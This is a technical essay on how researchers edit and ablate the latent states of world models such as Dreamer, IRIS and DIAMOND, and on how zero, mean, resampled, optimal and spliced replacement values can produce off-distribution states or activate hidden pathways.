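# Whether edited world-model latents stay on-distribution and stay meaningful

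## World-model latents and the ways an edit can fail

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, given what has happened so far and the action an agent is about to take. It might predict the next screen of a video game or the next position of a robot arm. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) compares it to an internal simulator. An agent with a good simulator can do most of its practice there, which matters when real practice is slow, expensive or dangerous.

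A single image rarely contains enough information to predict what happens next. For example, one frame of the Atari game Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that the true state of the environment is mostly hidden, so competent behavior requires an internal belief about that state and a way to update it as observations arrive. A world model's latent state is the set of numbers that represents this belief.

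Researchers edit a world model's latent state to find out why an agent acts as it does. For example, to test whether the paddle moves right because the ball is on the right, they change the ball's position in the latent state, keep everything else the same, and watch the paddle. But the latent state consists of unlabeled numbers, so an edit can easily produce a combination that the network never produces on its own, or one that represents something other than what the researcher intended.

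### One step of a Dreamer-type model

Much of the work on editing concerns Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and collaborators, or models built along similar lines. Dreamer's latent state has two parts: a recurrent state h, which serves as deterministic memory, and a stochastic latent z, which the model samples afresh at every step. In the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, call DreamerV3, one time step looks like this (x is the observation, a the action, "~" means "sampled from", and a hat marks a prediction):

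```
recurrent state    h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
posterior          z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
prior              ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
decoder            x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)
reward head        r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)
continue head      ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t | h_t, z_t)
value head         v(R_t | h_t, z_t)
policy             a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)
```

The model first computes h_t from the previous recurrent state, the previous latent and the last action, without using the new image. If the agent has a current image, an encoder combines it with h_t and outputs the posterior, a distribution from which the model samples z_t. If there is no image, the model samples z_t from the prior, which depends on h_t alone. In the first Dreamer, z_t was a vector of real numbers. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, replaced it with a set of categorical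 codes, each chosen from a fixed list.

Every other component takes both h_t and z_t as input. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward head predicts the reward, the continue head predicts whether the episode goes on, the value head estimates the total reward still to come (R_t), and the policy picks the action. None of them receives the screen directly. The latent state is an attractive place to intervene because a change there reaches all of them at once.

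Training pulls the prior and the posterior only partly together. DreamerV3 penalizes the KL divergence between them (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) with two losses. The loss that moves the prior toward the posterior has weight 1, the loss that moves the posterior toward the prior has weight 0.1, and both switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. A trained model can therefore still have a gap between what it infers from an image and what it would have predicted without seeing the image.

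*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent uses its world model in a loop of three activities. The agent trains the world model on stored experience, trains its policy on sequences that the world model predicts, and then acts in the real environment to collect more experience. The second activity is called imagination. It starts from a latent state that the model inferred from a real, stored observation. The policy then picks an action, the model updates h, and the prior supplies z, and these steps repeat with no new images. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. DreamerV2 uses rollouts of 15 steps and DreamerV3 uses rollouts of 16.

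When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the policy without lookahead planning. If someone edits the latent state during play and the paddle moves the other way, the edit worked through the policy's direct response to that state. The model's forecasts shaped the policy during training, but no forecast ran between the edit and the action. A claim such as "the agent moved because it foresaw a miss" would therefore need different evidence.

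### Models that carry something else

DIAMOND, the agent that Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) present in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, has no compact state of this kind. It generates the next frame directly by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in steps, with a buffer of recent frames and actions as context. The policy and the reward model each have their own image network and recurrent memory. A researcher could move the ball by editing the frames in the buffer, but the policy's memory would still hold information about the ball's old position.

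*Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) describes STORM as keeping a stochastic latent z_t and a learned prior, but with a transformer over the past sequence in place of Dreamer's h. Joint-embedding models (JEPA) also drop the decoder. They predict the embedding of what comes next instead of reconstructing pixels, which Yann LeCun argues wastes capacity on visual detail that doesn't matter. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels shouldn't be the goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost. Without a decoder, someone who edits a latent can't see a picture of the edited state.

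Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), falls between these because it has a decoder but no recurrent state. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a continuous representation, and a transformer predicts the next representation from those of past frames and actions. The policy, reward and value heads attach to special agent tokens, which attend to all the other tokens but can't be attended to by them. An edit to the latest frame's representation therefore leaves the earlier frames in context unchanged, with the ball still in its old position. A consistent edit would presumably have to change several frames.

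### Moving a ball from left to right

The simplest edit adds something to the state. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, write it as the factual state plus a one-time change:

```
s* = s + δ
```

After this single change, the model runs on its own for 12 steps. It is a 192-dimensional recurrent network trained on two colliding objects. To move a ball from left to right, δ has to change whatever the network uses to represent the ball's horizontal position, and ideally nothing else. Other methods overwrite part of the state with zeros, an average, or values from another run.

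Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, edited hidden states on Breakout in IRIS, a world model that turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. Zhang first fitted a linear probe, a regression that recovers the ball's horizontal position from the hidden state (R² of 0.85), then pushed the hidden state at layer 5 along the probe's direction by increasing amounts. Larger pushes changed the next-token predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 between the size of the push and the size of the change.

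Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representation. It is some evidence for that, but KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed toward a ball on the right. Increasing the push along almost any direction the network responds to would raise the KL. The effect for the ball was also small. A push of size 40 along the ball's direction gave a KL of 0.002, compared with 0.033 along the paddle's direction. Zhang concedes that shifting along one direction is a coarse intervention.

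"Move the ball to the right" also doesn't specify whether the ball keeps its velocity. Liu and Chen settle such questions in advance. Their basic edit changes one velocity component of one object and holds all positions and all other velocity components fixed at that instant. Later positions and collisions may differ, as expected from the changed velocity. In a Dreamer-type model, the editor must also choose whether to change z_t, h_t or both. If only z_t changes, the memory in h_t still reflects a history in which the ball was on the left.

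### Natural compared with what?

A worry that an edited state is "unnatural" needs a comparison, and there are at least three sets of states to compare it with.

Inferred states are those the model reaches while it receives observations, with z_t drawn from the posterior. Imagined states are those it reaches some number of steps after the last observation, with z_t drawn from the prior. History-conditioned states are those it could reach at the current step given a particular history. All three also depend on the policy, since a beginner and an expert at Breakout encounter rather different game states.

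The 1-nat allowance is one reason to expect inferred and imagined states to differ, and errors can also build up over a rollout. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of 50-step rollout, each collected from 1,000 random starting states for each trained model. Posterior-informed rollouts predict only one step ahead from a state just updated with an observation. Closed-loop prior rollouts run without observations while the policy chooses actions from the current latent state, as in Dreamer's imagination. Open-loop prior rollouts also run without observations but replay a fixed list of actions, so the actions gradually stop matching the state.

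Berger and colleagues took their out-of-distribution starting states from those unedited rollouts, picking the states on which an ensemble of five separately trained predictors disagreed most. Evidently, a model can reach unusual states even when nobody edits it.

History narrows the set of plausible states much further. In a Dreamer-type model, the past codes and actions fully determine h_t, so only z_t can still vary. If the ball was at the far left one frame ago, a state with the ball at the far right is nearly impossible given that history. An edit that puts it there could still pass any check against states pooled from ordinary play, because the ball may be on the right in half of them.

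A single experiment can move through several of these regimes. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a later study in the same two-object setting, supplies observations for frames 0 to 4, masks frames 5 and 6, supplies frame 7, and then runs the model without observations for 12 steps. The edit happens at frame 7, so the edited state should be compared with states just after an observation that follows a two-frame gap. The state five steps later should be compared with states five steps into a rollout.

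It is more useful to define off-distribution by how rare a state is, or how far it lies from the states that do occur, than by whether it is impossible. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the categorical distributions for z, so every combination of codes has a nonzero probability and none would count as impossible. But from a fixed starting state, with finitely many codes and actions, h can take only finitely many values after a given number of steps, so nearly any small change to h would produce a value that can't occur.

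### Typical is not the same as meaningful

Suppose a researcher finds the "ball to the right" direction by comparing stored states with the ball on the right to stored states with the ball on the left. A good Breakout agent follows the ball, so in these data the paddle tends to be on the right whenever the ball is, and the direction may well move both. The edited state would then be typical of the states the model reaches, but it would represent the wrong situation, because the researcher wanted to move only the ball. If the agent then holds the paddle still, the researcher learns very little about how it responds to the ball.

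The researcher wanted a state with the ball far right and the paddle far left, which a competent agent seldom reaches. The correct edit therefore produces an unusual state, and the better the agent, the more unusual that state is. Useful counterfactuals are often rare, since a researcher could simply wait for a common situation to occur. A method that pulls every edited state toward typical ones may also move the paddle back toward the ball.

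Typicality matters because the decoder, the heads and the policy were fitted only to states that occurred in training, and nothing guarantees sensible outputs on other states. This makes atypical states suspect, but it doesn't prove that they cause harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common editing methods often move representations away from the natural distribution, but they argue that some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a weight matrix W, and the stray part v of the edit satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is the same as without v. They add that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. For example, the same v could mislead someone who wants to know what each individual weight contributes.

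Whether an edited state stays meaningful needs a separate test from whether it stays on-distribution. Recovering "ball on the right" from the edited state with a probe is a weak test because, as Liu and Chen point out, the dynamics may not use a quantity that a probe can decode. They also require that the model, when run forward from the edited state, follow the future that the changed scene would really have had. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that several latent configurations may explain the same observations, so there is not always one correct target state. The counterfactuals it describes partly avoid this difficulty because they change the action and keep the inferred latent state. Editing the latent state itself does not avoid it, so Liu and Chen also compute a native counterfactual, the state that the model reaches when it receives the changed scene through its normal input.

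### Three failures

An edit can produce an off-distribution state, meaning one so far from every state in the relevant comparison set that the outputs of the decoder, heads and policy don't indicate how those components normally behave.

The dynamics can erase the edit, so that after some steps the rollout continues much as if the ball had never moved.

An edit can also trigger abnormal computation, in which a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural states becomes active and produces the output.

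These failures can occur together, and one can hide another. When Berger and colleagues started rollouts from unusual states, the latent states drifted back toward familiar regions, though they treat this as an observation and not a firm finding. If edited states behave the same way, a rollout can look ordinary a few steps after a bad edit. Abnormal computation is even harder to notice, because a hidden pathway can produce exactly the behavior the researcher predicted, as Grant and colleagues show with constructed examples. For instance, an edit could move the paddle right, as expected, through a pathway that never runs in normal play.

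## Choosing between a zero, a mean and a sampled replacement value

Suppose a researcher removes the ball's position from a latent state to test whether the paddle still follows the ball. The next layer needs a number in every slot, so the researcher must choose a replacement value, and different choices can give very different results.

Researchers call a replacement an ablation when its purpose is to remove information. Let A(x) be the value that one part of a network takes on input x, and let Ã be the value that replaces it. There are five common choices:

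```
zero        Ã = 0
noise       Ã = A(x + ε),    ε ~ N(0, σ²)
mean        Ã = E[A(x′)],    averaged over inputs x′ in a dataset
resample    Ã = A(x′),       with x′ drawn at random from the dataset
optimal     Ã = a*,          a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]
```

In the last line, M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Optimal ablation therefore uses the single constant that changes the output least on average. The first four definitions follow *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), and the fifth comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

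Noise ablation differs from the others because its replacement value still depends on x. The researcher adds random noise to the input (in a language model, to the vectors that represent words) and lets the part take whatever value results, so some of the original information can get through. Li and Janson compared noise with an optimal constant on factual prompts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Without ablation, GPT-2-XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the words that named the subject lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing them with the constant lowered it to 8.7%.

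### An average value and an average effect

Mean ablation and resampling use the same dataset but are different operations. In mean ablation, the researcher averages the values and runs the network on the result. In resampling, the researcher runs the network on many natural values, one at a time, and averages the outputs. If A is a value drawn from the dataset and f is everything the network does after the edited part, mean ablation gives f(E[A]) and resampling gives E[f(A)]. These are equal when f is linear, but in a neural network f usually isn't, so the two methods can differ by more than sampling noise.

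A world model might have a latent that is −1 when the ball is on the left and +1 when it is on the right, each half the time. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes. If a later unit squares this latent, the unit outputs 1 on every natural state. Resampling the latent also always gives 1, which correctly indicates that the unit doesn't depend on the ball's side. Mean ablation gives 0, and a researcher could easily conclude from this drop that the unit does depend on it. Zero ablation gives the same misleading result here because the mean is zero.

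For a smooth function of one variable, the size of the discrepancy is roughly

```
E[f(A)] − f(E[A]) ≈ ½ · f″(E[A]) · Var(A)
```

In the example, the second derivative is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula gives exactly the gap of 1. Mean ablation is therefore fairly safe when a value varies little, or when the later layers respond to it almost linearly. It is risky when the values fall into separate clusters, because the mean can land in the empty space between them.

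A replacement value in that gap can also activate pathways that are inactive in normal play. For example, a network can use two layers of rectified units to build a unit that computes max(0, 1 − |A|). This unit outputs 0 when A is −1 or +1, so it never fires in normal play, but it outputs 1 at the mean of 0.

The same thing happens with the categorical codes in Dreamer-type models. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the chosen option (a "one-hot" code). The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is not one-hot, and neither is the all-zero list. A decoder that has only received codes with a single 1 might draw two faint balls, one ball in the middle, or something else.

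### Resampling and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues argue that resampling is probably the most principled of the first four options. Each replacement is a value the network has produced, so it is more likely to have the properties later layers rely on, such as the few extremely large activations that often appear in language models. A zero is usually off-distribution unless the network was trained with whole layers randomly switched off. Resampling also lets the researcher decide what to hold constant by choosing which inputs to sample from.

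The drawback of sampling replacement values is noise. In the experiments, each ablation used values from 15 other prompts. The ablated layer's own contribution averaged about zero across these samples but varied a lot between them.

They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured a direct effect and a total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score (the logit) of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the change affect the rest of the network. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also break later layers that depend on it.

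This happened because later layers compensated. After McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they call the Hydra effect. Some late layers also normally push down the score of the leading word, and they did this less when the score was already lower. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off units), so dropout can't be the cause.

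This result weakens the case for treating natural values as a complete solution. McGrath and colleagues used resampling throughout, and the later layers still behaved differently than in an unedited run. A small total effect is also poor evidence that a part is unimportant, because a part can do a great deal in normal operation even if removing it causes little damage.

A similar misreading is possible with world models even if they don't repair themselves in this way. If a researcher replaces z in a Dreamer-type model and the paddle still follows the ball, z may have guided the paddle before the edit, and the ball's position may now come from h instead.

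### Deleting information and inserting false information

A replacement value can hurt performance by removing information the network needed, which Li and Janson call deletion, or by adding wrong information, which they call spoofing. If a resampled value indicates that the ball is on the left when it is really on the right, the agent may do worse than it would with no information about the ball. The mean can spoof too. If the latent increases steadily as the ball moves from left to right, its mean represents a ball in the middle rather than an unknown position.

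People who ask how much a part matters usually want to know the effect of deleting it. Li and Janson therefore look for the replacement with the least spoofing, which leads to the optimal constant a*, defined as the constant with the lowest loss. They also prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants would give, and that average can't be lower than the loss from a*.

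To test how much this matters, they ablated attention heads and other components of GPT-2-small, one at a time. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is John. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. They argue that any loss above the optimal level is due to spoofing. If so, most of the damage researchers had measured on this task was not caused by the component's information being missing.

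Resampling came out worse than the mean here, even though resampled values are natural and means often aren't. This fits Li and Janson's account, because a value from another sentence can carry a specific wrong name, while an average over many sentences is vaguer.

The main weakness of the optimal constant for world models is that it can be far from any value the network produces. If the output is proportional to the earlier latent that is always −1 or +1, the optimal constant under squared error is 0, the same impossible value as the mean. The constant also depends on the dataset and the loss. The value that least disturbs the next prediction might not be the one that least disturbs a 15-step rollout, so a researcher would have to say which loss was used. Because the method picks the constant that raises the loss least, its results are best read as a lower limit on how much the loss rises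 without the part.

### The same circuit, several scores

The choice of replacement also affects larger claims about how a network works. A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers test one by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the normal behavior remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated this test on a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task, varying the details of the test.

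The score was the ablated model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The circuit scored 87% as first published, with mean ablation. The score was systematically lower when Miller and colleagues used resampling instead. Ablating at every word position, rather than only at those the circuit specified, also lowered it. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it a lot, and the median was well over 100% when that ablation was position-specific. Using more prompts to compute the mean also raised the score.

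Miller and colleagues argue that asking which of these scores is right is an incomplete question, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose exact program they know. At each position in a string, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference answer assumed the same ablation as the search.

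In general, means and resampled values remove only information that varies across the dataset, so for Breakout the choice of frames matters as much as the choice of formula. Values sampled from all Breakout frames remove information about the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks, but leave any information about the walls, which never move. Values sampled from frames that differ only in the ball's position come much closer to removing information about the ball alone. As with the comparison sets described earlier, the frames should also come from the same stage of a rollout as the edited state.

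Setting activations to zero isn't always more damaging than setting them to their mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of feature maps (the grids of responses that each filter gives across an image) in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Zeros were significantly less damaging than means, so the team used zeros for all its other experiments. This is probably because the networks used rectified units, which output exactly 0 whenever their input is negative. Zero is then an ordinary value that means the feature is absent, while the mean puts a weak trace of the feature everywhere. The attention and feedforward outputs that Li and Janson ablated in GPT-2 have no comparable value that marks a feature as absent.

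Some conclusions stay the same when the replacement value changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models and tested them with zero ablation. They found that removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and feedforward blocks hurt that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one way of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. They also compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type, since removing that much of a network is likely to do some harm whichever components are chosen. This kind of comparison controls for part of the damage caused by the replacement value itself.

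### Two ways to resample

Even "resample" is an incomplete description, because it doesn't specify whether the resampled value can be zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something meaningful, and they often use ablation to find the features that matter most. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random seeds. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much ablating them hurt the language model's performance, then checked how many of the top 50 from one autoencoder had a close match in another, meaning a feature that points in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at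 least 0.7).

Marginal resampling replaced a feature's activation at every word with a random draw from all of that feature's activations, including the zeros. Support-preserving resampling left zeros alone and replaced each positive activation with another positive one. With marginal resampling, 4.0% of the top 50 features had a match in another autoencoder, compared with 83.0% with support-preserving resampling. Among all the features in the autoencoder, important or not, 46.6% had a match.

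These percentages measure whether the features selected by the ranking reappear in a second training run, not whether they are the most important ones. But we can learn little about GPT-2 from a ranking that changes almost completely with the random seed.

The two methods differ so much partly because the autoencoder allows at most 64 of its about 3,000 features to be active at once. Nearly every marginal draw is therefore zero, so marginal resampling nearly amounts to switching the feature off. Zero ablation gave a similar figure, 5.5%.

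Switching features off causes trouble because a few extremely large activation values put about 97% of GPT-2's variance at this layer along a single direction. Each autoencoder builds that direction from its own set of features, and the parts of those features that point elsewhere cancel out. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so these seed-specific features rank highest. Swapping one positive value for another presumably disrupts the cancellation less. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the two methods nearly agreed, at 77.5% and 85.0%.

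Keeping the zeros doesn't always solve the problem. In Pythia-1.4B, another language model, it raised the figure only from 0.0% to 27.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, which has a less dominant direction, both methods gave 92.5%.

Marginal resampling tests whether a feature's presence matters, while support-preserving resampling tests only whether its strength matters, because the pattern of zeros still indicates where the feature was active. If a researcher wants to remove the ball from a latent state, support-preserving resampling wouldn't work, because it would leave the information that a ball is there.

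A categorical code should be resampled as a whole. Suppose a code has 32 equally likely options and someone resamples each of its 32 entries separately. Every entry would get a natural value, either 0 or 1, but only about 37% of the resulting lists would contain exactly one 1, as a valid code must.

### Token ablation in IRIS

The evidence so far comes from language models and image classifiers. Zhang's study of the world models IRIS and DIAMOND on the Atari games Breakout and Pong includes a direct comparison of replacement values. IRIS represents each frame as a 4 × 4 grid of 16 tokens, each from a codebook of 512. Zhang replaced these tokens with zeros, a mean, or a random codebook entry, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next predictions changed.

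The three replacements ranked the 16 grid positions in much the same order. In Breakout, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) was 0.93 between zeros and means and above 0.99 between zeros and random entries. Under all three, the most important token covered part of the score and the bricks. Replacing it gave a KL above 1.0 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

A random codebook entry might never appear in the cell where it is placed, such as a piece of paddle among the bricks. Resampling would avoid this by using the token from the same cell of another frame. So none of the three replacements was sure to be natural for its position, and the comparison doesn't show what effect a natural one would have.

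Two methods can also rank tokens identically but disagree about how much each one matters. If ablating three tokens with means gives KLs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, while zeros give 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the rank correlation is 1, but two of the tokens look important only when zeros are used. Li and Janson's data include a real example. They compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful method, which takes the replacement from a matched sentence with different names. Means and resampling agreed with it almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.825 and 0.828. Yet the optimal loss was 33.0% of the loss from means and 17.7% of the loss from resampling, so resampling typically did nearly twice as much damage.

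Rankings can also agree because every method has the same bias. The most important token in Zhang's test is the first of the 16 in its frame. IRIS predicts tokens in sequence, so more predictions come after that token than after any other in the frame, which could make it look important whatever value replaces it. The spatial evidence is mixed for Zhang's conclusion that tokens containing game objects matter most. In Breakout, the study gives a correlation of about 0.56 between the KL and distance from the ball. Read literally, this means that tokens farther from the ball mattered more, which would fit the conclusion for the bricks and the score but not for the ball. In Pong, the correlation was only about 0.13.

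The high correlations from Zhang's pushes along probe directions have the same limitation as the rank correlations, because a tiny effect that grows steadily scores as well as a large one. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle than on the ball, because equal pushes had a much larger effect along the paddle's direction. But the natural spread of states may differ between the two directions, so the same push could be modest in one and far outside the normal range in the other. Measuring each push in standard deviations of the natural states along its direction would make the comparison fairer. Zhang compared the probes with a random model and with shuffled labels, but a similar check for the pushes would need pushes of the same length in random directions.

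Zhang intervened only on IRIS and used only probes on DIAMOND. At the narrowest point of DIAMOND's network, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.81. In one of the later layers, a linear probe did worse than always guessing the average (R² of −0.27), but a small nonlinear network reached 0.91, so that layer encodes the position nonlinearly. Averaging activations there, or pushing them along a linear direction, could easily produce a value that doesn't correspond to any ball position.

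### Which value for which question

Resampling is the best default for testing whether the ball's position affects the agent's choices. The samples should come from frames that are alike in everything except the ball, and the researcher should report the spread across samples as well as the average. When the values form a single cluster, using their mean instead takes less compute. The researcher can check this substitute quickly by comparing the two methods on a small set of states. If the results differ by much, the network is responding to the mean differently than it does to real values.

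Zero suits the broader question of whether the model needs anything from this part, including information that never changes. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction for the Mary-and-John task. They recommend zeros when the study should include the mechanism that decides the next word should be a name, and means when it should cover only how the model picks the right name. Zero is also reasonable for rectified units that often output zero, but it is a bad choice for a categorical code.

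The optimal constant suits questions about capacity, such as how well the world model could predict if this part carried no information about the current input. Because noise degrades information without fully removing it, it suits questions about sensitivity.

Replacing a latent with a zero, a mean or a sampled value can't show what the agent would do if the ball were on the right. That takes a value that means "ball on the right", and the obvious source is a donor, an unedited run in which the ball was there. The copied value is on-distribution by itself, but it may not fit the rest of the state it is copied into.

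## Why a state spliced from real parts can still be unreal

Splicing values from a donor run into a latent state can create a combination that never occurs naturally, even when each value comes from a real run. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc, with one state at its right edge and another at its top edge. Combining the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point outside the disc, √2 (about 1.41) radii from its center.

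Grant and colleagues make this argument and prove a general version of it. Copying coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. If the set of natural states is convex (without dents or holes), it meets this condition only when it is a box aligned with the axes.

If both states are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9.5% of the spliced states fall outside it. Splices fail more often when the coordinates are strongly correlated. A good Breakout agent keeps the paddle under the ball, so the two positions lie in a narrow diagonal band when plotted against each other. Combining the ball position from one game with the paddle position from another usually gives a state outside that band.

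### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three editing methods move the internal states of Llama language models.

Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions to a state from one condition, to turn it into a state from the other. Grant and colleagues applied it to 100 contexts at each layer of the model.

They also ran 2,000 activations through a sparse autoencoder, described earlier, and replaced them with its reconstructions without changing any feature.

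Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of a state that encodes a chosen variable. It learns a change of coordinates, A, that gives the variable a few coordinates of its own, which a mask D selects. The edit copies those coordinates from a donor and converts the result back:

```
ĥ = A⁻¹( (I − D)·A(h_recipient) + D·A(h_donor) )
```

Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts A until the edited network gives the output expected if only that variable had changed. Boundless DAS, the version tested on 1,000 states, also learns how many coordinates to copy.

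They compared edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one cloud of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a baseline that compared natural states with each other. Even plain reconstructions diverged, so editing through a sparse autoencoder starts from a state that has already moved. The divergence for DAS is unsurprising because its training objective rewards only the right output, not a natural state. Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements show that divergence is present, not that conclusions drawn with the methods are wrong.

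### A unit that fires only after an edit

A small network shows how divergence can produce the right output for the wrong reason. It has four inputs and three rectified units, and a positive score means class A:

```
unit 1 = max(0, 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5·x4 − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3
```

Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], and mean-difference patching adds this to a class-B state to turn it into class A.

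| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
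| Average of class A | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits succeed, since both edited states now count as class A. But in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which the edit switched on and which never fires on natural states of either class. This makes unit 3 a hidden pathway, a term that Grant and colleagues also apply to directions and whole circuits. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the edit had found what makes a state class A.

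One safeguard they suggest is to check which rectified units fire. This would catch the edit in case 1 but not the one in case 2, where only unit 1 fires, with the same value of 0.25 as on a real class-A state. But in case 2, unit 1 fires only because of the 0.5 in the fourth input, which is 0 in every natural class-A state.

Grant and colleagues also suggest projecting the edited state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of natural class-A states. After projection, unit 3 is inactive and the state no longer counts as class A. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect.

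This test is weaker than it looks, because the projection would have canceled the edit's effect in this network whether or not a hidden pathway was involved. For both edited states, the nearest point in the hull is the class-A average, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. The network never produces this state either. It lies halfway between two states that count as class A, but it is the only point on the line between them that scores 0. As with mean ablation, the problem is that an average can fall in a gap between natural states.

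### Harmless, dormant and harmful changes

Some divergence doesn't matter, such as the earlier example of a stray part v with Wv = 0. Directions like v make up the null-space of the weights W. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any stretch of computation ψ and any set of natural states X:

```
N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }
```

The behavioral null-space is the set of changes to a state that don't affect the policy's action. For example, suppose a policy uses only whether the ball is to the left or right of the paddle, not how far away it is. An edit might combine a distance of five pixels with a paddle position that otherwise occurs only with a distance of twenty. This combination is new to the network, but the policy picks the same action as long as the ball stays on the same side.

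The formula also suggests a way to test whether the stray part of an edited state, v, is harmless. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states closest to the edited one and treats the part of the edited state that lies off that surface as v. They then add v to many other natural states. If the output barely changes in every case, v counts as harmless.

The weakness of this test is that the other states may not cover every situation that matters. Grant and colleagues describe dormant changes, which have no visible effect in the contexts tested but alter the output elsewhere. They extend the small network so that it chooses among three classes, with the highest score winning and ties going to A:

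```
A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5·unit 3
B = 0.25
C = unit 3 + context − 1
```

For the edited state in case 1, A and B both score 0.25, and C scores the context minus 0.5. The network therefore chooses A, as the researcher intended, when the context is below 0.75, and C when it is above. By the same calculation, no natural state leads to C until the context exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only with low context values would see nothing wrong. In a game, the context might be the number of lives left, and an edit that seems to move only the ball could also make the agent reckless on its last life.

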